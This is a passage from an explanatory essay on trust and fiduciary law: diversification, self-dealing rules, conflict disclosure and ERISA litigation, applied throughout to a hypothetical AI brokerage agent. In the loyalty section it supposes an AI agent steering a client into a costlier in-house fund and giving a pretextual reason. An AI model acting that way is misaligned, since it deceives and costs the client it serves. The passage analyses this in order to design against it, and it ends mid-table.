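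The bank argued that a lack of diversification could make it liable only if there were also "elements of hazard" in the stock itself. It proposed seven tests of quality, including competent management, a record of paying dividends and a leading position in the industry. Kodak, a "blue chip" that many mutual funds owned, passed them. The court refused to limit prudence so rigidly and upheld the finding that the bank should have sold by August 9, 1973, less than three months after the death. The trial court had ordered the bank to pay $6,080,269. An intermediate court cut this to $4,065,029 by measuring the loss differently, and the Court of Appeals affirmed the lower figure.

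All seven tests were applied to Kodak alone, so they could not reveal what was wrong with the portfolio. When holdings are unequal, the sum of their squared weights replaces 1/N in the variance formula. A 71 percent holding adds 0.71², or about 0.504, to that sum by itself, while two equal holdings add up to 0.50. On the earlier assumptions about volatility and correlation, the Janes portfolio was therefore slightly riskier than two stocks held in equal amounts, however many other companies it contained.

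The same bank managed a trust for the family of Charles Dumont, whose will of 1951 expressed the "desire and hope" that his trustee would keep his Kodak shares. The will allowed a sale only for "some compelling reason other than diversification of investment" and released the trustee from liability if the shares fell. The bank and its successor kept almost the whole trust in Kodak through the collapse of the 1970s and for more than two decades afterward. In December 2001 the trustee decided that Kodak's weakness in the digital market was a compelling reason to sell.

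In *Matter of Dumont*, the trial judge, Calvaruso (2004), explained that a clause like this cannot abolish the duty of prudence but helps determine what is prudent for a particular trust. Calvaruso thought the trustee still had to watch the company, the market and the family's needs. The court ordered the trustee to pay more than $24 million for failing to sell, but the law firm Dorsey (2006) reported that an appellate court reversed that order in February 2006. In a third Kodak case, New York State Courts' *Matter of Hunter*, a trial court ruled that the trustee should have sold at least 95 percent of the shares by July 31, 1987.

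A legal list would have treated Kodak the same way in all three trusts, whereas the prudence standard led to a different result in each. An AI agent with a fixed rule to diversify would have sold Dumont's shares at once, against his written wishes. But an agent that obeyed every preference for a stock would give a client's passing remark that she has always liked Kodak as much weight as a carefully drafted clause in a will.

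### What trustees did after the reform

States adopted the prudent investor rule in different years, so Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could compare changes in trusts after a state's reform with changes over the same period in states that still had the old law. In their first study, published in 2007 and covering 1986 to 1997, they found that institutional trustees held about 2 to 4 percentage points more stock after their state's reform, mostly in place of government bonds. The share of trust assets in stock rose by roughly 15 points over the 1990s, and the estimated effect of the reforms accounts for at most a third of that. The rest may reflect a general trend, or the influence of the new Restatement in states that had not yet legislated.

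Their 2017 study drew on more than 52,000 annual bank reports to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) from 1986 to 2008. The reform raised stockholdings by 3.34 percentage points on average. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also asked whether the extra stock went to trusts that could bear the risk. They had no data on individual trusts, so they grouped banks by average trust account size, reasoning that a larger trust can better survive a bad year and that its beneficiaries probably have other money.

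The quarter of banks with the smallest accounts, averaging less than about $165,000, showed no consistent effect. For banks between the 25th and 90th percentiles, stockholdings rose by about 4 to 5 points. The results for the largest accounts varied with the statistical method. The change started after each state's reform, with no sign of an earlier trend, and grew over the following five years or more. Gradual change makes sense because selling everything at once would have cost the trusts more in taxes.

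The study also found signs of rebalancing. After the reform, trusts' year-end values followed the market's January-to-September return more closely than before, but not its full-year return, even though the trusts held more stock. This would happen if trustees sold some stock after it had risen and so missed part of any later gain. They do not seem to have bought stock after it fell, perhaps because they needed the cash to pay beneficiaries.

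After the crash of 2008, critics such as Stewart Sterk argued that the prudent investor rule had encouraged trustees to hold far too much stock, and some of them wanted lists of approved investments back. The absence of any consistent increase in stock at the banks with the smallest accounts counts against that argument, but a bank's average could conceal trusts with too much stock for some beneficiaries and too little for others. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could show that trustees changed their mix of stocks and bonds when the law changed, but they could not test whether trustees had diversified more, because the data did not distinguish a trust with one stock from a trust with five hundred.

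### Lists, standards and expert opinion

A legal standard goes out of date, as a list does, unless someone regularly revises what it requires. Chancery's legal list recorded the lesson of one crash, and many American trustees were still following it two centuries later. The prudent man rule was a standard, but it also went out of date because courts took its content from old cases and not from what investors had learned since. The economist Harry Markowitz published the mathematics of diversification in 1952, and the Restatement took another forty years to adopt it.

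The objection to tying the law to expert opinion is that the law also adopts the experts' mistakes. Distrust of shares was once respectable opinion. Financial History (2024), a magazine, describes how the prudent investor rule allowed trustees to invest in many new classes of asset. The safety of a mixture of such assets depends on estimates that may be wrong. If a crash raised the correlation among the client's twenty stocks from 0.25 to 0.7, their combined volatility would rise from 21 to 34 percent even if no single stock became more volatile. Every trustee who had relied on the lower correlation would discover the error at the same time.

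The reformers limited this danger by writing only part of portfolio theory into law. Spreading money across stocks with equal expected returns and equal volatility reduces risk at any correlation below 1, so the duty to diversify does not depend on a precise estimate. But economists disagree about how much stock a 55-year-old should own, so the Restatement does not set any general level of risk as prudent. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff likewise do not say whether the shift from bonds to stocks was wise.

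The designer of a financial AI agent could make the same distinction. The requirements to judge the whole portfolio and to avoid uncompensated risk are secure enough to build in permanently. The split between stocks and bonds should depend on the client's circumstances, and the estimates behind it should be easy to revise. In the 1990s thousands of banks made those estimates more or less separately. A single model with a million clients would apply any mistaken estimate to all of them, so the firm that deploys it needs a way to find and correct errors quickly.

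## What does the duty of loyalty forbid?

The client's second unstated expectation was that neither her agent nor the firm behind it would take a hidden commission. Suppose the brokerage can put her $400,000 into either of two funds that track the same stock index. An outside company runs one and charges 0.05 percent a year, while the brokerage runs the other and charges 0.65 percent. If the index returns 6 percent a year before fees, after ten years she would have about $713,000 in the outside company's fund or about $674,000 in the brokerage's. She would get nothing in return for the $39,000 difference, since both funds hold the same shares.

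The duty of prudence already forbids wasting her money on fees, and the duty of loyalty addresses the brokerage's reason for wasting it. Over the ten years, the brokerage would collect about $33,000 in fees from its own fund and nothing from the other fund. Trust law traditionally forbids a trustee from acting when it has such an interest, even if the decision turns out well for the beneficiary.

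### Profits that an honest fiduciary must give up

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford Market for a child. When the lease was about to end, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse the trustee of fraud, but still ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits. King admitted that this seemed hard, since the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for the trust, few leases would ever be renewed for beneficiaries.

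In 1966 the House of Lords went further in *Boardman v Phipps*, where the beneficiaries had gained from what the fiduciaries did. A family trust owned 27 percent of a badly run textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, thought the company would be worth more under new control. The trust declined to buy more shares, so the two men bought them with their own money, using information they had obtained while representing the trust. They then reorganized the company and sold some of its assets. The trust made about £47,000 on its shares, and the two men made about £75,000 on theirs.

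Another beneficiary sued, and the House of Lords ordered the men, by three votes to two, to hand over their profit. A possible conflict of interest was enough to make them liable. The trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, and his own plans would have made it hard for him to advise them impartially. But the court allowed the men generous payment for the work that had produced the profit.

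### No further inquiry

When a trustee buys property from the trust or sells property to it, American courts apply the "no further inquiry" rule. The beneficiary can cancel the transaction by proving that the trustee was on both sides of it. The trustee may not defend the transaction by showing that the price was fair or that the trust benefited.

In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) imagines a trust that must sell a Monet to pay taxes. The trustee sends it to a public auction at Sotheby's and buys it himself for $10 million, when nobody else would pay more than $9.5 million. The beneficiaries can claim the gain if the painting later rises to $15 million, or let the sale stand if it falls to $5 million. A trustee who knows this will not bid, and the trust will receive $500,000 less.

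The law has long recognized three ways around the rule:

- The terms of the trust may authorize the conflict, expressly or by implication, as when someone makes her son both trustee and beneficiary.
- The beneficiary may consent, provided she knows her rights and the material facts and the terms are fair.
- A court may approve the transaction in advance if it finds that the transaction is in the beneficiary's best interest.

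Courts have often read authorizations narrowly. In *In re Anneke* (1949), a trust document gave the trustee "absolute and uncontrolled discretion" over investments and entitled the trustee's bond department to commissions. For more than twenty years, the trustee bought bonds at slightly below face value and sold them to the trust at face value. The Minnesota Supreme Court still held the trustee liable for the losses, because the document did not clearly permit the trustee to sell its own bonds to the trust. Under that approach, a sentence in the brokerage's terms about "affiliated products" would be weak evidence that the client had accepted the more expensive fund.

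Legislatures have added exceptions for whole classes of transaction. A bank that acts as trustee may usually keep the trust's cash in its own accounts and invest in funds it manages. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, does not presume a conflict when a trustee buys such a fund prudently, though the trustee must report its fees from the fund every year. Even so, Langbein writes that a trustee breaches its duties by choosing its own fund when the fund's costs and performance are persistently and materially worse than those of competitors. By that standard, choosing a fund that costs thirteen times as much as a competitor tracking the same index would clearly be a breach.

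### Why taking must cost more than it gains

A fiduciary controls the records and usually knows more than the beneficiary, so a disloyal one may never be caught. Disgorgement, a court order to hand over the profit from a breach, is then too weak a deterrent. Suppose the brokerage hides its interest in the costlier fund, gains an amount G and has a probability p of being found out. It keeps G if nobody finds out and has nothing left if somebody does, so it still expects to gain (1 − p)G. If a court also imposes a penalty F, the brokerage expects:

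(1 − p)G − pF

The scheme stops being profitable when this is zero or less, which requires F to be at least G(1 − p)/p. If p is one quarter, the penalty must be at least 3G. G is about $33,000 for the client's account, so with disgorgement alone the brokerage would still expect to keep about $25,000. Removing that incentive would take a further penalty of about $100,000. If only one scheme in twenty were discovered, the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain.

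This calculation follows the economic approach in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (Cooter and Freedman, 1991), which also explains why courts refuse to inquire further. Courts treat the appearance of disloyalty as proof of it, which raises p instead of the penalty. Suppose clients discover half of all conflicts but can prove harm in only half of those. If a client must prove harm, p is one quarter and the necessary penalty is 3G. If she only has to prove the conflict, p is one half and the penalty falls to G.

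The choice of remedy also affects deterrence. *Remedies for Breach of Fiduciary Duties*, an economic analysis of trusts, explains why the beneficiary should be able to choose between damages for her loss and disgorgement of the trustee's gain. Damages deter a breach when the loss is larger, and disgorgement does so when the gain is larger. In the fund example, the client would choose damages, because she has lost both the $33,000 in fees and the growth on that money. Kelly (2023) also considers it optimal to give the beneficiary this choice. The choice fully deters breaches only if they are certain to be detected, so *Remedies for Breach of Fiduciary Duties* argues for a punitive multiplier when they are not.

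Courts seldom apply such a multiplier, but they have sometimes awarded more than the ordinary loss. Mark Rothko's executors sold his paintings to galleries in which some of the executors had interests. In 1977 New York's highest court held the executors liable for the later rise in the paintings' value as well as for the low prices.

The formula assumes the fiduciary cares only about money and courts make no mistakes. A large multiplier would ruin an honest fiduciary whom a court wrongly found disloyal. The multiplier is also unnecessary when the fiduciary acts openly, because p is then close to 1. Boardman had told the trustees and some of the beneficiaries about his plan, so deterring concealment was a poor reason for the court to take his profit.

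### Sole interest or best interest?

The traditional sole-interest rule requires a trustee to act only in the beneficiary's interest. Cases like Boardman's led Langbein to propose a best-interest rule instead. A court would presume that a conflicted transaction was improper, but the trustee could rebut that presumption by proving that he had acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

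Langbein argues that the strict rule made up for a court that was poor at establishing facts. When the Court of Chancery settled the rule around 1800, witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody cross-examined them. In 1747 Lord Hardwicke had refused to let a trustee keep land bought at a public sale, because a trustee had the power to conceal any fraud. Modern courts can demand documents and question witnesses, and trustees must keep records and disclose important facts.

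He also argues that the rule punishes conduct that helps beneficiaries. In the 1955 Illinois case *In re Will of Gleeson*, a landowner died fifteen days before planting season. Her trustee had been farming the land as her tenant. Good tenants were hard to find at short notice, so he told two of the beneficiaries and leased the land to himself for another year. The court accepted that he had been honest and that the trust had lost nothing, but it gave the trust his profit from the crop. The ruling could lead other trustees in his position to leave the land idle.

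Company law once treated directors' conflicts much as trust law treats trustees' conflicts. It now generally allows a director to do business with the company if the director discloses the conflict, disinterested directors approve the transaction, and the transaction is fair. Langbein thinks trust law could make a similar change without causing many more lawsuits, since the trustee would still bear the burden of proof. He would also make a trustee pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs if the trustee could prudently have asked a court for advance approval but did not.

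Melanie Leslie, a trust-law scholar at Cardozo School of Law, replied that Langbein underestimates how much disloyalty his test would permit. Shareholders can sell their shares, and investors may notice bad management, but trust beneficiaries often cannot leave, and many are children or have no financial training. A trustee who sees a good transaction can already ask the beneficiaries or a court for approval, so the strict rule prevents fewer good transactions than Langbein suggests. Leslie also values the rule's clear message that trustees should not do business with the trust.

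*Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* (Boxx, 2006) describes Leslie's proposal to treat professional and amateur trustees differently. Leslie would keep the strict rule for professionals, because their dealings with related companies are hard to find in complex statements. Family members and other amateurs could defend themselves by showing good faith, because most have never heard of the rule, so it cannot deter them. Boxx doubts that amateurs are easier to watch, since relatives who resent one another may tell each other nothing. She suggests making professional trustees easier to replace, which would give them a reason to respond to beneficiaries.

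Existing law already combines a strict rule with a more lenient one. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary can cancel an unauthorized transaction between the trust and the trustee personally, but when the trust deals with a company related to the trustee, the trustee may rebut the presumption of conflict. Leslie objects that large financial firms do most of their self-dealing through related companies, so this exception nearly abolishes the strict rule for professional trustees. Boxx replies that cautious professional trustees will dislike a rebuttable presumption almost as much as an irrebuttable one.

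A best-interest test already applies to people who manage someone's affairs under a power of attorney. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* quotes the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which an agent who acts with care "for the best interest of the principal" is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

The tests give the same answer about the more expensive fund. Unless a statute makes an exception, the sole-interest rule would let the client reverse the investment because the brokerage profits from it. The best-interest rule would require the brokerage to prove that a prudent adviser would pay 0.65 percent for something available at 0.05 percent. The tests differ if the brokerage cuts its fee to 0.03 percent. Its fund would then leave the client about $1,300 better off after ten years than the outside fund, but only the best-interest rule would protect the brokerage's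 choice.

Langbein's point about records seems stronger for an AI agent, but a record of its orders does not show whether the fee influenced them. An agent might recommend the costlier fund and cite its "convenient account reporting", and a court would still have to work out whether that was the real reason. The best-interest rule avoids part of this difficulty because the court considers whether a prudent trustee in the same position would have expected the transaction to benefit the beneficiary. Leslie's concern about professionals also applies, since the deployer is a large firm with many related products and the client is unlikely to study its statements. For software, a sensible compromise would be to ban undisclosed gains outright and apply a best-interest test to conflicts that the client knows about and that someone independent can check.

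### Investment advisers may disclose instead

US investment advisers already follow a looser rule than trustees do. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the publisher of an investment newsletter bought shares shortly before recommending them to subscribers as long-term investments. The recommendations tended to raise the price, and the publisher then sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about this practice, known as scalping.

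The Supreme Court held that the SEC could obtain an order requiring disclosure without proving that the publisher intended to harm its clients or that they had lost money. It read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as intended to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest", including those that might influence an adviser unconsciously. An adviser who sincerely believes in a recommendation must therefore still disclose any earnings from it. The same reasoning fits a model whose training or instructions tilt it toward certain products, even if it does not intend to deceive.

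The SEC's 2019 interpretation requires full and fair disclosure of conflicts of interest. An adviser that already has a conflict cannot say only that it "may" have one. A client can consent implicitly, for instance by reading the disclosure and continuing with the service. But an adviser cannot rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. If a conflict is too complex to explain to a retail client, the adviser should eliminate it or reduce it enough that it can explain it.

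To meet this standard, the brokerage would have to tell the client something like: "We earn 0.65 percent a year if you choose our fund and nothing if you choose the other, which tracks the same index. At 6 percent growth, our fund would leave you about $39,000 poorer after ten years." Few clients would agree after reading that. A link to a long brochure would be less likely to put them off, but also less likely to produce informed consent.

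A client's consent to a conflict does not excuse bad advice, because the SEC separately requires advice to be in the client's best interest. An adviser does not always have to recommend the cheapest product, but it should have a reason to think that another product's features justify a higher price. Two funds that track the same index differ in few features that could justify one.

### When disclosure fails

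Disclosure protects the client only if she can correct for the conflict it reveals. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some participants estimated each jar's value after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who could examine the jars closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and the estimators in only one of these groups learned how their adviser was paid.

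The advisers with a conflict suggested values averaging about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that some advisers exaggerated to counteract the discount they expected, while others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

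Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is meant to protect. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or refusing to help the adviser earn a fee. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

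Later experiments have not always found harm. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that advisers did not expect disclosure to change the other person's response much and did not regard deception as more acceptable after it. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict avoided one more often, and their advice improved.

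These results suggest that disclosure is more useful for discouraging avoidable conflicts than for helping clients cope with the ones that remain. The experiments involved strangers, small sums and usually no threat of a lawsuit, so they cannot show how often disclosure backfires in real advisory firms. A client might feel less social pressure from software than from a human adviser, but she would still have to guess how far to discount its advice, which the estimators misjudged. The brokerage could spare her from guessing by having the agent compare all available funds without access to the brokerage's revenue.

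### Loyalty to several people

A trustee with no personal stake may still face a conflict between beneficiaries. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, counts the resulting duty of impartiality among the recurring problems of trust law. Suppose a $400,000 trust pays its income to a widow for life and leaves the capital to her children. Bonds paying 4 percent would give her $16,000 a year, but after twenty years the children would receive only the original $400,000. Stocks that pay 1.5 percent in dividends and grow by 5 percent a year would give her $6,000 in the first year and leave the children about $1,061,000.

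Any choice the trustee makes will disadvantage one of the beneficiaries, so an instruction to act solely in "the beneficiary's" interest does not settle the matter. The duty of impartiality requires the trustee to give due regard to each beneficiary's interest under the terms of the trust, which need not mean treating them equally. The trustee may favor income if the trust document describes the widow's support as its main purpose, but may not favor her merely because she calls more often or because the children are too young to object.

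Advisers with many clients also face conflicts between those clients. Suppose an AI agent buys 100,000 shares of a small company for a thousand clients. Its own orders push up the price, so it buys the first half at $20 and the second half at $21. If it fills the largest accounts first, wealthy clients will regularly get the better price. Charging everyone the average of $20.50 would avoid this. The SEC does not require any particular method of allocation, and an adviser may take clients' different objectives into account. But the adviser must disclose the conflicts that its method creates in enough detail for clients to give informed consent. An agent that trades for a million people therefore needs to choose deliberately the order in which it processes their accounts.

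## How do courts decide whether a fiduciary has failed?

Suppose the client had hired a human adviser, and after five years her $400,000 had shrunk to $240,000. She would normally have to show that he broke a duty and that the breach, rather than the market, cost her money, because the loss alone would not prove he had done anything wrong. In some disputes about loyalty, though, the adviser would have to justify his conduct.

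Pension cases show how courts work through these steps. Employees have often sued under ERISA, which takes its duties of loyalty and prudence largely from trust law. Most of the recent cases concern 401(k) and similar plans, in which each employee has an investment account and chooses funds from a menu. The employer usually appoints a committee to draw up the menu, and the committee members are fiduciaries.

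### What the claimant must allege

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the fiduciary usually asks the judge to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a breach plausible. If the judge lets the case proceed, the claimant can demand the fiduciary's emails, minutes and other documents, a process called discovery. She therefore has to allege that a decision was careless before she has seen how the fiduciary made it.

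Comparing prices is one way around this difficulty. In the Supreme Court case *Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015), employees objected to six funds on their plan's menu. The plan offered the retail version of each, although an investor of its size could buy a materially identical institutional version for a lower fee. The trial judge ruled for the employees on three funds added in 2002 because Edison had no credible explanation for the higher fees. The lower courts rejected the claim over the other three, added in 1999, as too late, because ERISA allows at most six years to sue after a breach and the employees had sued in 2007.

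The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the duty to keep monitoring investments is separate from the duty to choose them carefully. If a prudent committee would have reviewed the 1999 funds in 2004 and replaced them, failing to do so was a new breach, and the employees had sued in time. The Court did not decide how often or how thoroughly Edison should have reviewed its funds, since that depends on the circumstances.

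Fiduciaries of a retirement plan must evaluate each fund on its menu themselves, even though employees make the final choice and can often avoid an expensive fund. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), a lower court had dismissed a claim about high fees because the university's menu also included the low-cost funds that the employees preferred. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, so offering good funds does not excuse fiduciaries for also offering a bad one.

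Claims that a fiduciary misjudged an investment's value are harder to bring. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), as summarized by Justia, a bank's employees held its shares in their retirement plan and the price fell. They argued that the plan's fiduciaries should have known from public and inside information that the shares were overpriced. The Supreme Court refused to presume that fiduciaries of such plans act prudently, but it still made them difficult to sue. A claim that they should have outguessed the market from public information will generally fail. A claim based on inside information must identify a lawful alternative that a prudent fiduciary would not have considered more likely to harm the fund than to help it.

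A hypothetical example shows how difficult the second condition is. A plan owns a million of the employer's shares and buys 10,000 more each month. If the shares are overpriced by $5, halting purchases saves the plan $50,000 a month. But if the halt frightens investors and pushes the price $1 below its fair value, the plan's existing shares lose an extra $1 million, at least for a while. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court also recognized that employees might sue such a fiduciary for buying if the price fell and for not buying if it rose.

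### Does a claimant need a comparable fund?

In *Anderson v. Intel*, the Supreme Court is considering a claim about retirement funds that have no cheaper equivalent. A former employee is challenging the funds, which put part of their money into hedge funds and private equity and then performed poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) explains that the question is whether such a complaint must include a "meaningful benchmark", an investment similar enough for a useful comparison. Sidley's *ERISA Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Intel because the proposed comparison funds followed different strategies.

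According to PLANADVISER's *Intel Urges SCOTUS to Use Apples to Apples Benchmark in ERISA Case*, Intel argues that funds have different aims and that some try to protect savers from large swings in value. A fund that falls less in a crash may well trail the market in a boom. Funds can also do badly by chance. Suppose a plan offers twenty funds, each with a one-in-ten chance of finishing in the worst tenth of its category over five years. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, so most committees overseeing such plans would have a fund that looked like a mistake.

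October Three's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Intel Hedge Fund Litigation* describes the argument that a strict benchmark rule would protect the most extreme conduct, because no close comparison exists for it. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed with the Ninth Circuit's result but emphasized that a claimant can also plead facts that suggest a flawed process. This seems right, because a claim that the committee never met needs no benchmark, unlike a claim based on poor returns.

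The Court heard the case on October 6, 2026 (WKNO, *Supreme Court case could impact how Americans save for retirement*, 2026), and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reports that several justices favored requiring meaningful comparisons when a claim relies on underperformance. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA's fiduciary rules, also supports Intel, as PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case* reported in July.

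### When the fiduciary must justify the deal

In a prudence case, the claimant must ultimately prove that a breach was more likely than not. A claim about a conflicted transaction is easier to start, because ERISA prohibits certain dealings outright and lists the exceptions separately. The Supreme Court's *Cunningham v. Cornell Univ.* (2025) concerned TIAA and Fidelity, which offered investments in Cornell's plans and also kept the account records. Employees alleged that the plans paid between $115 and $200 a year per person for record keeping, when about $35 would have been reasonable.

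The lower courts dismissed the claim. The appeals court wanted the employees to allege facts showing that the service was unnecessary or the price unreasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Under the provision at issue, employees need to allege only that:

- the fiduciary caused the plan to enter a transaction;
- the fiduciary knew or should have known that the transaction involved the supply of goods, services or facilities;
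- the other side was a "party in interest", a category that includes plan insiders and firms that serve the plan.

The fiduciary must then plead and prove that an exception applies, for instance because the service was necessary and the price reasonable. ERISA has 21 such exceptions, and the Labor Department has added hundreds more. The Supreme Court thought it made little sense to require employees to disprove them all before knowing which one the fiduciary would rely on, especially when the fiduciary would have the relevant facts.

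If the client whose brokerage put her money into its own expensive fund sued for imprudence, she would have to show that a careful adviser would have chosen something else. Under the sole-interest rule for trustees, she would usually only have to show that the brokerage had a conflict of interest.

### Keeping records and accounting for the money

Trust law also puts the burden of explanation on trustees through the duty to account. A beneficiary can require a trustee to show what came into the trust, what went out and why. If the account includes a payment the trustee had no power to make, the court strikes it out and treats the trustee as still holding the money. If the trustee carelessly failed to collect a debt, the court adds the missing sum to the account. In both cases the trustee must make up the difference personally.

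Suppose a trustee's account includes $30,000 for "repairs to the house", with no invoice, contract or photograph. The trustee must support the entry, so the beneficiary does not need to prove that the repairs never happened, which she may be unable to do. If the trustee cannot support the entry, the court may disallow it and order him to repay the $30,000.

Courts resolve doubts caused by missing records against the trustee because only he could have kept them. A rule that favored him would reward a dishonest trustee for keeping none. English law applied similar reasoning outside trusts in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest stones that would fit the setting. The principle can be harsh on a trustee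 who did repairs and lost the invoices, but he could easily have avoided the problem by keeping them.

### Judging the decision by what was known

The court compares the fiduciary's conduct with that of a prudent person familiar with such matters. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University*, Sotomayor (2022) quotes the requirement to judge care "under the circumstances then prevailing". The investment's later performance does not settle whether the choice was prudent.

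Suppose two plan committees choose the same fund. The first compares its fees and risks with those of three alternatives, questions the manager and writes down its reasons. The second chooses it because a member's golf partner recommended it. If the fund then falls by 30 percent, the first committee has probably met its duty and the second has not, although their employees lost the same amount. A federal appeals court wrote in 1983 that "a pure heart and an empty head are not enough", so the second committee's sincerity would not help it.

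Minutes, consultants' reports and emails are therefore central evidence. They can show which alternatives the committee considered, whether it understood the fees and whether anyone followed up on a warning. Hiring an expert helps, but the committee must still give the expert accurate information and consider whether the advice makes sense. Even with good evidence, judges may find several choices acceptable. Under *Hughes*, courts must give due regard to the "range of reasonable judgments" open to a fiduciary. The law firm Steptoe's *An ERISA Retirement Plan's Diverse Investment Menu* describes this deference as a thumb on the scale in the fiduciary's favor.

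The Labor Department has now described what a careful process should cover. As Almazora (2026), in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*, explains, a rule completed on December 8, 2026 lists six factors for choosing the funds on a plan's menu:

- performance;
- fees;
- liquidity, or how quickly investors can turn the fund into cash;
- valuation, or how reliably anyone can price what it holds;
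- a benchmark for its performance;
- complexity.

A committee that works through these factors, reaches a reasonable judgment and acts on it will count as having met the duty of prudence. The rule is a safe harbor, so compliance protects the committee, but other prudent methods remain lawful. It takes effect 65 days after official publication and does not apply to earlier decisions.

The department wants to make it easier for plans to offer private equity, private credit and cryptocurrency funds. Critics warned that committees could treat the draft rule as a six-item checklist. The final version therefore requires a reasonable judgment and a choice that follows from the analysis. It also drops a statement that compliant fiduciaries would be "presumed" prudent, but still says their judgment is entitled to deference. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement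 Plan Investments* (2026) praises the rule as flexible and neutral between types of asset. Judges may read ERISA differently from the department, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

The Labor Department's view of prudence has changed with the government. In 2025 it withdrew a 2022 warning about cryptocurrency and a 2021 statement urging caution on private equity. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that officials expect to make environmental and social funds a rare choice. A fiduciary who relies only on the latest guidance to define prudence will have to revise that definition often.

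### The trustee who did nothing

Monitoring also means asking for information. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1979), an English trust owned 99.8 percent of the shares in a family property company. The company's directors began speculating on development and bought land opposite the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, before they had permission to build what they planned. The project failed, and the company lost a large sum.

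The bank that served as trustee had not chosen the project. It attended annual meetings, read the company's yearly accounts and relied on the directors, as a small shareholder might. The judge held the bank liable because a prudent person with almost complete control of a company would have asked for regular information about the board's plans, and with that information the bank could have stopped the project. The judge also thought that a professional trust company owes a higher duty of care than an unpaid amateur, because it offers special skill and charges for it.

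The case shows that documenting a process may not be enough of a defense. The bank could document what it had read, but that material was inadequate for an investor in its position. The bank had also learned enough about the directors' plans to know it should ask more.

### Why company directors get more freedom

Courts review company directors much less closely. Under the business judgment rule in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise. If the directors had a disabling conflict of interest, they lose the presumption and may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

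One reason for the lighter review is that companies need to take risks, and personal liability would discourage directors from taking them. Suppose a project has equal chances of earning a company $30 million and losing it $10 million. The company's expected gain is $10 million. A director who owns 1 percent of the shares expects to gain $100,000 from it. If there were a 5 percent chance that a court would make her repay the company's loss, her expected liability would be 0.5 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $250,000. She would rationally reject a project that the shareholders want. (All these numbers are invented.)

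Shareholders can also limit the damage from one board's bad decision by owning shares in many companies, and they can vote the directors out. Judges are not especially good at choosing factories or mergers, either. These reasons apply weakly to a client who has all her retirement savings with one adviser.

Even directors must inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying what it was worth. The state legislature soon let companies exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, though not for disloyalty. ERISA, by contrast, generally voids plan terms that relieve fiduciaries of responsibility.

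### From the breach to the loss

A careless process does not always cause a loss. A plan at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds sold its employees' shares in Nabisco, a food company formerly in the same group, after the decision-makers had met for an hour at most. Takeover bids then raised the price sharply. In *Tatum v. RJR* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the plan's fiduciaries had not investigated properly, and required the company to prove that a prudent fiduciary would have sold anyway, not merely that one could have.

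When the case returned to the trial court, the judge concluded that a prudent fiduciary would have sold at that time, partly because a fund holding a single stock is so risky, and the employees recovered nothing. Other federal appeals courts leave the burden of proving causation with the employee. Putting it on the fiduciary seems fairer once the employee has proved a breach and a related loss, because the fiduciary's carelessness is why nobody knows what a proper investigation would have found.

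A court may measure the loss by comparing the actual result with that of a prudent portfolio over the same period. Suppose the client whose $400,000 became $240,000 after five years had an adviser who carelessly put all of it into one company. The table shows her damages under different assumptions about the prudent portfolio. All the returns are invented, and the dollar amounts are rounded.

| Return on the prudent portfolio | Its value after five years | Damages |
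|---|---|---|
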